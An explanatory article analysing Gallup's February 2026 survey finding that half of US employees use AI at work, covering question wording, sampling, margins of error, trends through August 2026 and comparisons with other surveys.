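# Gallup's February 2026 survey of AI use at work in the United States

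## What Gallup asked and what it found

Gallup is an American company that has polled the public for more than ninety years. It also sells employers surveys of their own staff and advice on managing them. Since 2023 it has asked American workers how often they use artificial intelligence (AI) at work. In the first of these surveys, 21% of employees used AI at least a few times a year. In February 2026 that share reached 50% for the first time, and news outlets reported that half of American workers now use AI. In that survey, 13% of employees used AI daily.

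### The survey and its publication

Gallup took its first three readings a year apart, in the second quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. It has taken one every quarter since the third quarter of 2025, according to the dates in Our World in Data's *Share of US employees who use AI at work a few times* (2026), which reproduces Gallup's series. The February 2026 reading was the sixth. Gallup has since published figures for May and August, when the share of employees using AI at work edged up to 52% and then 53%.

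Gallup conducted the survey on the web from February 4 to 19, 2026. The respondents were 23,717 adults working full or part time for organizations in the United States. All of them belonged to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of adults whom Gallup recruits by random sampling. The margin of sampling error for the full sample is plus or minus 0.9 percentage points.

Gallup published the results on April 13, 2026, in two articles by Andy Kemp. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives the headline figures and also covers productivity, staffing and fear of job loss. *AI in the Workplace* looks at employees whose organizations make AI tools available, and at why some of them use the tools often and others hardly at all. The Associated Press covered both articles in O'Brien and Sanders (2026), *‘I don’t need help’*, which Fortune carried the next day. That story adds interviews with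 workers and a few figures missing from Kemp's text, such as how worried employees were in 2025 about losing their jobs.

Gallup has a commercial interest in the subject. The website where it publishes articles about the series for managers, such as Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), also lists AI adoption among its advisory services, and both April articles end with an invitation to employers who want help. This interest probably matters more for the advice than for the survey figures. Kemp concludes that managers should actively support AI use, which is close to recommending what Gallup sells. The 50% figure comes from a plain question put to a random sample, and there is no obvious way Gallup's interest in selling consulting could have changed it.

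### The question and its answers

Gallup asks, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role?" Respondents pick one of seven answers. The most frequent is "daily", followed by "a few times" a week, a month or a year. The other three are "once a year", "less than once a year" and "never".

Gallup then sorts the answers into groups. Its tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, defines "total AI users" as employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more, and "frequent" users as those who use it a few times a week or more, including daily. Infrequent users are those who answered "a few times a month" or "a few times a year". Employees who use AI less often than that are non-users.

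| Answer | Group | Fourth quarter of 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Frequent user | 12% | 13% |
| A few times a week | Frequent user | 14% | 15% |
| A few times a month or a few times a year | Infrequent user | 20% | 22% |
| Once a year, less than once a year, or never | Non-user | 54% | 50% |

Gallup's articles give the shares for daily, frequent and total use. Most of the other cells were calculated by subtraction, so some may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

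The question names no product, so the 50% depends partly on what respondents counted as AI. Most users seem to have taken it to mean chatbots. When Gallup asked about types of tool in 2025, more than six in ten of those who used AI at work named chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% named writing and editing tools, and 14% named coding assistants, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Someone who relies on AI in a search engine or scheduling program without noticing it may well have answered "never".

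The phrase "in your role" limits the question to work, but not to tools the employer provides. Gallup would count an employee who pastes a work email into a chatbot on a personal account as a user, even if the employer has not adopted AI. This is one reason the share of employees who use AI (50%) can be higher than the share who say their organization has integrated it (41%).

The scale also measures how often people use AI, but not how much. An employee who has a chatbot check one paragraph every morning gives the same answer as a programmer who works with a coding assistant for eight hours every day. Someone who makes three requests in a year counts as a user.

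The scale has no answer for once a week. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, uses AI weekly for mundane tasks. If that means once a week, the nearest answer is probably "a few times a month", which would make her an infrequent user. The threshold for frequent use is a little higher than once a week, although journalists, and sometimes Gallup itself, describe the frequent group as people who use AI weekly.

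Gallup counts employees who use AI at work "a few times a year" or more often as users, and those who use it "once a year" or never as non-users. Someone who tried a chatbot for a single work task last spring therefore counts as a non-user. Few people seem to use AI only once a year, but grouping them with those who never do causes some confusion over how many workers "never" use it.

### The headline results

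Kemp reports that in February 2026, 50% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 28% used it a few times a week or more, and 13% used it daily. The figures for the previous quarter were 46%, 26% and 12%.

The 50% figure includes the 28%, which includes the 13%. Out of every hundred employees, 13 used AI every day, another 15 used it a few times a week, and 22 more used it between a few times a month and a few times a year. The other 50 used it once a year at most.

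Among employees who used AI, a little over half used it frequently, including the roughly one quarter of users who used it daily. The other 44% used it infrequently. Gallup did find that half of employees use AI, but a large part of that half use it only occasionally.

The four-point rise since the previous quarter breaks down similarly. Roughly two points came from infrequent use, one from use a few times a week and one from daily use. These are changes in the overall shares, so they do not show which individuals changed their habits. Some people may have started using AI while others who already used it moved up a category. The 50% mark is significant only as a round number. Given the margin of error, the true share in February could have been slightly under half, but that would not change the overall pattern.

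### Misreadings of the figures

About one employee in eight used AI daily, so the most consequential mistake would be to read the 50% as a measure of daily use. "Half of workers use AI" is easy to misread this way because the present tense suggests a habit. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* explains that the figure covers any use across a year, which is nearly right, though a single use in the year would not count. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* opens with half of "Americans" using AI at work, but the survey covered only employees. The 50% is a share of that group, which excludes retired people, students without jobs and the unemployed.

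Another error concerns growth. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* describes use as "up 21%" on three years earlier. But 21% was the level in 2023, which Fortune (2026) also gave as the starting point in its January report on the preceding survey. Use rose from 21% to 50%, an increase of 29 percentage points, or about 138% in relative terms. TechRadar also calls the change since the previous quarter, from 46% to 50%, "a rise of 4%", but it was four percentage points, or about 9% in relative terms.

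Gallup's figure of 49% who "never" use AI comes from the fourth quarter of 2025, and Kemp reported it for that quarter in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*. *Gallup: AI Hits 50% Workplace Adoption*, a news item from Enterprise DNA, which sells data and AI training, wrongly presents it as a finding of the February survey, perhaps because it fits with the headline figure of 50%.

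For February, the closest equivalent to the share who answered "never" is the share of non-users. In a June 2026 article on laid-off workers, Gallup put that share at 50% of currently employed workers. The article also gave a 28% share of frequent users, which matches the February figure. The 50% includes people who used AI once a year or less as well as those who never did. Kemp's text on the February survey gives no separate share for "never", but it can be roughly estimated. In late 2025, 46% of employees counted as users and 49% answered "never", which leaves about 5% who used AI once a year or less. If that group stayed the same size, around 45% of employees would have answered "never" in February.

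Enterprise DNA also misreads the employer figure. It concludes that because 41% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, the other 59% work where no formal integration has happened. But the question has allowed "don't know" as an answer since the third quarter of 2025, and 21% chose it in the fourth. The proportion was still one in five in May 2026, which Kemp describes in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* as unchanged from prior quarters. So in February only about four in ten employees can have said that their organization had not integrated AI.

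Tom's Hardware correctly reports the rise from 21% to 50%, but wrongly says that 21% of respondents said AI was transforming how work gets done at their workplace. In Kemp's article, only about one in ten employees of AI-adopting organizations strongly agree with that. The article gives 21% for a different question and a much smaller group, as the share of leaders using AI who say it has had an extremely positive effect on their productivity.

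### The other findings

Many of the survey's other percentages apply only to particular groups of employees. Of all employees, 41% say their organization has integrated AI tools to improve its practices, up three points from the previous quarter. Within those organizations, 65% say AI has improved their productivity and efficiency, which is roughly 27% of the whole workforce. Employees in those organizations are also more likely than employees in organizations without AI to say their employer is hiring and expanding (34% against 28%) and to say it is letting people go (23% against 16%). Among non-users who have AI tools available, 46% say they prefer to keep working as they do now and 43% say they are ethically opposed to using AI, as Kemp reports in the companion article. Of all employees, 18% think it very or somewhat likely that automation or AI will eliminate their job within five years,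 up from 15% in 2025. In organizations that have adopted AI, 23% think so.

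## How 23,717 answers become a national percentage

Gallup surveyed 23,717 people in February and published a percentage for all US employees. How well the sample represents the workforce depends mostly on how Gallup found those people and adjusted their answers.

### Recruiting the panel

Since 2004 Gallup has recruited members of the Gallup Panel by dialing random phone numbers or writing to randomly chosen addresses. People can't volunteer to join. Gallup puts the membership at about 100,000, and Gallup (2022) gives a typical recruitment rate of about 10%. Members earn around $5 for an average survey.

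Panels lose members all the time, so Gallup recruits by phone every month and by mail three or four times a year. It often aims the mailings at households likely to include someone from a group the panel is short of, such as adults under 30. In *Recruiting Probability Samples for a Multi-Mode Research Panel*, Rao, Kaminska and McCutcheon tested both methods on the Gallup Panel and found that mail worked better.

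Panel members fill in the workforce survey themselves on the web. This leaves out about 20,000 members who have no email address on file, though Gallup can reach them by mail or phone for other studies. They probably use AI less than others of the same age and education, so their absence may raise the 50% figure, but probably only slightly, because many of them are presumably retired.

Gallup counts only adults who work for an organization, so the survey also seems to leave out people who work only for themselves, such as freelance programmers.

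Many online polls instead use opt-in samples, made up of people who volunteered, often for money. The pollster cannot know how likely any given person was to take part, and so cannot soundly calculate a margin of error from the sample size. Making an opt-in sample bigger may not reduce its bias. This matters for a question about AI because people who volunteer for online surveys may well spend more time using software than most people do.

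Opt-in polls also attract careless and fake respondents. Raynes, in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, compared 2,220 Gallup panelists with 7,069 opt-in respondents who took a nearly identical survey. He applied 20 checks for problems such as rushing or repeatedly choosing the same answer, and 57% of the panelists passed all of them, compared with 38% of the opt-in group. Raynes was testing his own company's product, and the checks measure how carefully people answer, not whether they resemble the country. Automated respondents are a newer problem. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, cites research by Westwood in which fake respondents run by language models passed standard quality checks at very high rates. Random recruitment makes this much harder because only invited people can join.

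### Weighting the answers

Even a randomly recruited panel has too many of some people and too few of others, so Gallup gives each respondent a weight. The panel's usual procedure is to start from the person's chance of being selected, then adjust the weights until the sample matches the country on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The targets come from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

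In an invented example, 60% of respondents have a college degree but only 40% of the population does, and 60% of graduates and 35% of everyone else use AI. Without weighting, the survey would estimate that 50% of people use AI. Weighting counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each other respondent as one and a half, which lowers the estimate to 45%.

A survey like this would probably overstate AI use if it ignored education. Makridis, a Gallup-affiliated economist using data from the same panel, found that college graduates were 9 to 16 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than people who had never been to college, depending on what else he controlled for.

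The published targets describe all adults, including retired people, even though the survey is about employees. Gallup probably weights everyone who responds and then selects those with jobs. The first-quarter data in James and Pendell (2026), *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, also cover unemployed adults, which fits that explanation.

Gallup does not list industry or occupation among its weighting factors, although AI use varies more between industries than between most demographic groups. Kemp reported that 77% of technology employees used AI in late 2025, compared with 33% in retail. If the weighted sample had two too many technology workers and two too few retail workers in every hundred, the national figure would be about 0.9 points too high, which is as large as the survey's margin of error. Weighting by education and region will correct part of any such imbalance, but not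 necessarily all of it.

### Working out the margin of error

The margin of sampling error accounts for chance differences in who is sampled. If Gallup repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95% of the ranges it calculated at the 95% confidence level would contain the figure it would get by surveying everyone in the same way.

For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin for a result of 50% is

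1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 23,717) = 0.0064, or about ±0.64 points.

Gallup reports a margin of error of ±0.9 percentage points, compared with ±0.64 for a simple random sample of the same size. The margin is wider because Gallup weights the answers. When some people's answers count for much more than others', the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins. Here it is (0.9 ÷ 0.64)², or about 2, so the 23,717 answers give about the same precision as roughly 12,000 from a simple random sample.

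Because Gallup rounds its margin to one decimal place, the design effect could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2. That is slightly lower than the 2.25 to 2.46 that Kemp (2026) lists for the five earlier surveys in the series in *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?* These design effects are fairly high compared with the 1.34 that Pew Research Center (2026) reports for a June 2026 survey about news. Gallup evidently has to adjust its sample more heavily, but the sample is large enough to keep the margin of error small.

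Gallup's margin of ±0.9 points may be too narrow for the headline 50%, because it applies to the full sample of respondents and fewer people may have answered the AI questions. Makridis writes that only about 10,000 people per quarter answer them, though the total number of observations he reports works out closer to 13,000 per survey. He restricts his analysis to workers aged 20 to 65, but that could hardly remove half the sample. With the same design effect, the margin would be about ±1.4 points if the 50% rests on 10,000 answers, and about ±1.2 if it rests on 13,000.

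Makridis's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 are also a little lower. He estimates that 27.4% of workers used AI frequently and about 21% occasionally, or roughly 48% in total. His estimates and Gallup's come from the same panel, so much of the gap probably reflects different decisions about whom to include and how to process the data. The gap is another reason not to attach much importance to exactly when use crossed 50%.

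### Did AI use really rise between the two surveys?

The February survey and the previous one each have a margin of error, so the change between them is less certain than either figure alone. For independent samples, the margin on the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The previous survey had 22,368 respondents and a margin of ±1.0 point. Combined with February's ±0.9, the margin on the change in total use is about ±1.3 points.

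The table does the same for frequent and daily use, whose margins are smaller because the percentages are further from 50%. It also gives the margins that would apply if only 10,000 people had answered the question each time.

| Measure | Q4 2025 | February 2026 | Possible change before rounding | Margin on the change, full samples | Margin on the change, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
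| Total use | 46% | 50% | 3 to 5 points | ±1.3 | ±2.0 |
| Frequent use | 26% | 28% | 1 to 3 points | ±1.2 | ±1.8 |
| Daily use | 12% | 13% | 0 to 2 points | ±0.9 | ±1.3 |

The rise in total use is too large to be chance. Even if the reported four-point rise was only three points before rounding, it is more than twice the margin for the full samples and exceeds the wider margin in the last column.

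Frequent use probably rose too. Makridis reports an increase from 25.0% to 27.4% in his narrower sample, and because he gives the figures to one decimal place, rounding is less likely to explain the change.

The rise in daily use, from 12% to 13%, is borderline. A change of exactly one point would just exceed the margin of ±0.9, but the published figures are rounded, so the actual change could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two points. If each survey had 10,000 answers, a one-point rise could easily be due to chance. The best evidence that the rise was real is that daily use kept growing, to 15% in May, as Kemp reported, and 16% in August, according to Gallup.

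These calculations treat the two samples as separate groups of people, but they overlap. Makridis finds that more than 60% of the workers in his data took part in at least two surveys. The overlap makes comparisons between surveys more precise. If Gallup happens to draw unusually keen AI users and surveys many of them again three months later, both percentages will be too high, and most of the error will cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

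How much this helps depends on how consistent people's answers are. In Makridis's data, about 75% of non-users were still non-users in the next survey, and 77% of frequent users were still frequent users. His switching rates imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between whether a person reports using AI in one survey and whether they do in the next. If half of the respondents were the same in both surveys, the margin of error on the change in total use would shrink by about a sixth, from 1.3 points to 1.1. This is only an illustration, because Gallup's articles on the series do not give the actual overlap.

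Answering Gallup's questions about AI every three months may also lead some people to notice AI more, or even try it. There is no sign that this has had much effect, but comparing the same people's answers over time could not easily rule it out.

### Errors outside the margin

The margin of error assumes that the people who respond are, after weighting, like those who don't. Gallup (2022) says about 40% of the panel members it invites typically complete a one-week survey. With a 10% recruitment rate, this means about 4% of the people Gallup originally approached complete the survey, before accounting for those who joined the panel and later left. These are general figures from 2022, and the rate for the February survey may differ.

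NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in Panels* argues that pollsters should always count these earlier losses. In its example, a survey with a 60% completion rate has a response rate of about 1% once refusals and dropouts are included. NORC runs a rival panel and has an interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is right. Very low rates are normal even for well-run panels. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 92% of the panelists it sampled for a January survey responded, but the cumulative response rate was 3%.

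A low response rate biases the estimate only if the people who respond use AI more or less than similar people who don't respond. The bias could be in either direction. People who are happy to fill in web surveys may be more comfortable with new software, while the busiest office workers, who are often heavy AI users, may skip them. Gallup also loses some groups faster than others, including people under 30, Black and Hispanic members, and people with a high school education or less. Weighting restores each group's share of the total, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the members who stayed are not typical of their group.

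If this kind of error is stable, it affects the level more than the trend. For example, if the panel always overstated AI use by three points, the true figures would be 43% and 47%, and the rise would still be four points. Gallup's evidence that use is growing is therefore stronger than its evidence that the share is exactly half.

The meaning of "AI" is another source of error. Makridis notes that Gallup first shows respondents a definition, which covers any computer doing, or helping with, work people usually do. Taken literally, that would include a spreadsheet adding a column of numbers, which would make nearly every office worker a daily user. Since half of employees say they use AI once a year at most, most people are clearly relying on their own idea of AI. That idea has probably changed since 2023, as software companies have put the label on more of their products.

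Some people use AI without knowing it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared European workers' reports of using generative AI with businesses' reports of using AI, both from 2024. In some groups, many businesses reported using AI but few workers did, probably because the systems ran in the background. In a smaller number of groups, many workers reported using it but few businesses did, which is consistent with workers using chatbots on their own initiative. The two surveys asked about somewhat different things, so the comparison cannot be used to calculate an error rate. It suggests, however, that employees report more reliably on the tools they choose to open than on the AI built into their employer's systems.

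People who use AI a few times a year are more likely to misremember how often they use it than people who use it every day. In Makridis's data, 17.5% of occasional users appeared as non-users in their next survey. Some had presumably stopped, but others may have had the same habits and chosen "once a year" this time instead of "a few times a year".

People may also misreport their use on purpose. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. The students reported 30 points more use by their peers than by themselves. The researchers suspect that students hide their use out of shame, but KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI.

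Employees, by contrast, might exaggerate their AI use because most employers now want them to use it, as the interviewer suggested in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. Imas agreed that the context matters. The motives to hide and to exaggerate AI use should both be weaker in Gallup's survey than in one run by an employer, because respondents answer alone on a website and their boss isn't asking the questions. But a lawyer who worries that AI looks like cutting corners may still understate her use, and a manager who has spent the year telling his team to adopt it may overstate his.

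## How use grew from 2023 to August 2026

Over the little more than three years covered by Gallup's eight surveys, the share of employees who use AI at work rose from about one in five to just over half, and daily use rose from 4% to 16%. The August survey was the latest listed on Gallup's tracking page in late November 2026.

| Survey | Total use | Frequent use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% |
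| May 2024 | 27% | 12% | 4% |
| May 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Most of these figures come from Gallup's articles. The 2024 total comes from Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025), and the 2023 figure for daily use comes from a chart in The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*. The November 2025 survey, which Gallup assigns to the fourth quarter, began on October 30.

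### More users or more frequent use

AI use at work can grow because more employees use it or because existing users use it more often. Total use rises only in the first case, while frequent and daily use can rise in either.

More employees used AI, and a larger share of those users used it daily. In May 2025, 8% of employees used AI daily and 40% used it at all, so 20% of users were daily users (8 ÷ 40). That share rose to 26% in February 2026 (13 ÷ 50) and 30% in August (16 ÷ 53). Rounding in the published figures could move each share by a point or two, too little to affect the trend.

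| Survey | Infrequent users as a share of all employees | Frequent users as a share of AI users | Daily users as a share of AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10% | 52% | 19% |
| May 2024 | 15% | 44% | 15% |
| May 2025 | 21% | 48% | 20% |
| August 2025 | 22% | 51% | 22% |
| November 2025 | 20% | 57% | 26% |
| February 2026 | 22% | 56% | 26% |
| May 2026 | 22% | 58% | 29% |
| August 2026 | 21% | 60% | 30% |

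Total use rose by six percentage points in the first year, but frequent use rose by only one. The other five points came from people who used AI a few times a month or less. As a result, frequent users fell from 52% to 44% of all users.

In the following year, both kinds of growth contributed. Total use rose by 13 points, of which seven were frequent use and six infrequent.

Total use and frequent use each rose by another 13 points between May 2025 and August 2026. The share of employees who used AI infrequently stayed between 20% and 22%, and was 21% at both the start and the end.

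Many new users probably started with occasional use while earlier occasional users moved up to using AI several times a week, which kept the middle group about the same size.

At least half of the rise in daily use since May 2025, from 8% to 16%, came from a larger share of users using AI daily. The rest came from growth in total use. If daily users had remained 20% of all users, the increase in total use to 53% would have raised daily use to only 10.6%. By this method, growth in total use accounts for 2.6 points of the eight-point rise and the larger daily share for 5.4. Raising the daily share to 30% first, then adding the new users, gives about 4.1 points for the daily share and 3.9 for growth in total use.

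The balance between wider use and more frequent use also seems to have shifted within that period. Between May and November 2025, frequent use rose by seven points and total use by six, so growth came mainly from people using AI more often. Between November and February, it came mainly from more people using AI, as total use rose by four points and the share of users who used AI daily stayed at 26%. In the next six months, total use rose by three points, frequent use by four and daily use by three, so growth again came mostly from more frequent use. Chance and rounding could explain some of these shifts, which depend on changes of a point or two in the infrequent group, but the longer trend towards more frequent use is much clearer.

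### The supposed plateau at the end of 2025

Total use rose only from 45% to 46% between August and November 2025. In his January 2026 article on the November survey, Kemp described total use as flat and wrote that overall adoption appeared to be slowing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Americans are using AI at work* (2026), an Associated Press story, suggested that adoption among technology workers could be starting to plateau. That fit total use in the technology industry, which had risen by one point, but not frequent use, which had risen from 50% to 57%.

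The November survey could not show whether growth had stopped. Kemp lists a margin of error of ±1.0 point for each of the two surveys, so the margin on the change between them was about ±1.4 points. The measured one-point rise is consistent both with no growth and with a two-point rise, which is the average quarterly gain over the year to August 2026.

The same survey gave fairly strong evidence that people were using AI more often. Frequent use rose by three percentage points (margin of error about ±1.2) and daily use by two (about ±0.9). Kemp's headline was about the rise in frequent use. Any plateau was in the number of users, while use among them kept growing.

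Total use then rose by four points, two points and one point in the next three surveys, so any pause in late 2025 was over within a quarter. The total rise of seven points in nine months is far more than sampling error could explain. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, also reports growth over part of this period in another national survey, the Real-Time Population Survey, from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026.

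There may not have been a real jump in February 2026. An error in one survey distorts the changes before and after it in opposite directions. If the November sample happened to include slightly too few AI users and the true figure was 47%, the quarterly gains from August 2025 onwards would be two, three, two and one points, instead of one, four, two and one. A one-point error is within the survey's margin and would be enough to produce both the apparent stall in November and much of the jump in February.

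This was also the second time Gallup had described use as more or less flat shortly before it grew. In an article on its 2024 survey, Gallup wrote that nearly seven in ten employees never used AI and about one in ten used it at least weekly, and that these figures had barely changed since 2023. A year later, total use had risen by 13 points. Total use had already grown from 21% to 27% by the 2024 survey, mostly because more people used AI occasionally, but the two figures Gallup cited left out occasional users.

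### Whether growth has sped up

Other accounts of the same series describe growth as accelerating. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, on the May 2025 survey, opens with this claim, which was correct at the time because total use had risen six points in one year and 13 in the next. After the August 2025 survey found a further five-point rise in one quarter, The Decoder said growth was accelerating on all three of Gallup's trend lines.

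Total use has not accelerated since then. In the four quarters after August 2025, it rose by one, four, two and one points. Each drop in the last three gains could be chance, because the figures are rounded and the margin of error on the difference between two consecutive gains is more than two points.

Comparing the same months in different years is a better test. Total use rose by five percentage points between May and August 2025, but by only one between May and August 2026. The difference between those gains is four points before allowing for rounding, with a margin of error of about ±2.0 points if Gallup's 2026 samples were all about as large as February's. Growth in the number of users has therefore probably slowed since the summer of 2025.

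The first three surveys were yearly and the next five quarterly, which makes the speed of growth easy to misjudge. The 13-point rise over a year averaged just over three points a quarter, so growth was faster in the following quarter, when use rose five points. A chart that spaced all eight surveys evenly would show a steep climb until May 2025 and a much gentler one afterwards, even if use had grown at a constant pace.

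Quarterly surveys also measure the speed of growth much less precisely. The margin on the change between two surveys is about the same whether they are three months or a year apart, but converting a quarterly gain into a yearly rate multiplies both the gain and its margin by four. The five-point rise in the summer of 2025 equals 20 points a year, and the one-point rise that autumn equals four points a year, each with a margin of about six points. Growth over the two quarters averaged three points a quarter, close to the pace of the year before, although comparing the two yearly rates would suggest that it had collapsed.

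The yearly surveys don't show how use changed between one survey and the next. The 13 points gained between May 2024 and May 2025 could have come evenly over the year or mostly in the last few months, and there may have been a quarter with no growth. We therefore can't tell from these surveys when use began to speed up, or whether a one-point gain in a quarter, like the one in late 2025, was unusual.

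Comparing each May with the one before avoids the uneven spacing and any seasonal effects:

| Year to | Rise in total use | Rise in frequent use | Rise in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| May 2025 | 13 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| May 2026 | 12 points | 11 points | 7 points |

On this comparison, growth in the number of users sped up in the second year and then held roughly steady, while frequent and daily use grew faster each year. This is probably the best evidence that AI use at work has accelerated, though it is stronger for how often people use AI than for how many people use it.

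In the year to the August 2026 survey, total use rose by eight points, frequent use by nine and daily use by six. All three increases were smaller than in the year to May, mainly because the year to August leaves out the rapid growth of summer 2025. Frequent use has risen by two points in each of the last three quarters, and daily use by one or two. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) describes the change between February and May as "a steady increase", which fits these two measures better than acceleration or a plateau.

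Growth in total use should slow somewhat as the number of non-users shrinks. The 13-point rise in the year to May 2025 equaled 18% of the people who weren't using AI at the start of that year. The 12-point rise in the following year equaled 20%, because fewer non-users were left, so by this measure the pace had not slowed by May 2026. The figure for the year to August 2026 is 15%, so the shrinking pool of non-users does not fully explain the recent slowdown. The August gain was the same size as the one that prompted talk of a plateau in January, but a single quarter is still weak evidence of one.

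### Why the February records did not last

Tom's Hardware described the 28% rate of frequent use in February as an all-time high. Daily use, at 13%, was also the highest Gallup had found. Kemp reported higher figures for both in May.

Total and frequent use have reached a new high in every survey since the first, and daily use has done so in every survey since 2025. Gallup measures use every three months, so while it rises steadily, each record will usually last three months. A survey in which daily use did not rise would be more informative than another record, because that has happened only once in the series, between 2023 and 2024.

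## Why other surveys give different figures

In the months around Gallup's February survey, other American surveys reported figures for AI use from 18% to 78%. The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, and the 78% is the share of workers whose firm uses it, including those who don't use it themselves. Gallup's 50% is the share of workers who use AI, which can easily fall between the other two.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note (Allen, 2026), cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work already ranged from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024.

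### Other surveys of workers

The closest equivalent to Gallup's series is the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run online every quarter. They ask employed adults aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that 40.7% said yes in November 2025 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

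| Quarter | Gallup, any AI | Real-Time Population Survey, generative AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 35.1% | 5 points |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 45% | 37.4% | 8 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 46% | 40.7% | 5 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50% | 43.4% | 7 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 45.2% | 7 points |

Over the year in the table, the two series grew at a similar pace, Gallup's by 12 points and the Real-Time Population Survey's by 10. But in late 2025, when Gallup's figure appeared to plateau, the Real-Time Population Survey's rose by 3.4 points, its largest quarterly gain so far. This makes it more likely that the plateau was due to chance in Gallup's November sample.

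The two surveys agree less well about the year before. Bick and colleagues' figure rose only from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025, while Gallup's rose from 27% in May 2024 to 40% in May 2025. A constant difference in wording can't explain why Gallup's figure started below the other survey's and ended above it. Perhaps most of Gallup's growth came in the summer of 2024, or perhaps employees began to call more of their software AI.

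Most of the recent gap seems to come from occasional users. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 35.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, according to Allen. They made up 86% of all workers who said they used it, so fewer than 6% of workers used it but hadn't done so that week. In Gallup's November survey, 20% of employees used AI only a few times a month or a few times a year. Some of these employees will have used it in any given week, so the two groups are not quite the same, but the difference is large.

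The way the question is asked probably explains the difference. Someone who used a chatbot for work three times last year counts as a user in Gallup's survey, but might well say no if asked only whether they use generative AI for their job.

Gallup's survey and the Real-Time Population Survey gave the same figure for daily use in November 2025, 12% of workers. Allen's note makes Gallup's figure look lower because it compares the Real-Time Population Survey's 12% with the 8% that Gallup found in mid-2025, when fewer people used AI. The note also cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues, in which 33% of workers who used generative AI in December 2025 did so daily. That figure is a share of users, while the 12% is a share of all workers. The equivalent shares of users in November were 26% in Gallup's survey and 29% in the Real-Time Population Survey.

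The age limit makes a small difference in the other direction. Gallup includes workers aged 65 and over, and older people use AI less. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that roughly three-quarters of adults in that age group never use chatbots. If one worker in fifteen is 65 or over and half as likely as a younger one to use generative AI, including these older workers would lower the 43.4% for early 2026 to about 42%, which would slightly widen the gap with Gallup.

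Other surveys of workers also mostly give lower figures than Gallup's. Pew's survey of February 17 to 23, 2026, overlapped with Gallup's, and Gottfried and colleagues report that 38% of employed adults in it used chatbots for tasks at work. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that 39% of employed people surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in November 2025 said they had used AI tools in their current job in the past twelve months. The Society for Human Resource Management surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026 and found that 41% used AI for work, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026).

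Pew's figure is lower partly because it covers only chatbots. In 2025, a little over six in ten of Gallup's AI users used chatbots or virtual assistants. If that share was the same in February, just over 30% of employees used them, which is less than Pew found. The restriction to chatbots would then be more than enough to explain the gap.

The New York Fed's 39% is harder to explain. Anyone who had used AI at work even once in the past year should have said yes, whereas Gallup doesn't count people who use it once a year, so the New York figure should be at least as high as Gallup's 46% that month. The New York Fed's economists were writing about generative AI, and respondents may have understood "AI tools" in that narrower sense. Gallup's panel may also contain somewhat too many AI users, even after weighting.

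An earlier Pew survey shows how much depends on where researchers draw the line. In September 2025, Pew asked workers how much of their work was done with AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025) gives these results for employed adults with one job or a main job:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| All or most | 2% |
| Some | 19% |
| Not much | 27% |
| None | 38% |
| Not sure | 3% |
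| Had not heard of AI use in the workplace, so not asked | 12% |

In this survey, 21% of workers said they did at least some of their work with AI. Adding those who answered "not much" brings the figure to 48%, slightly more than the 45% Gallup had found the month before. Reports that "one in five workers" or "nearly half" used AI in late 2025 could therefore both be based on this survey.

### Surveys of firms

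The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has the largest sample of firms, about 1.2 million businesses with employees. It asks whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

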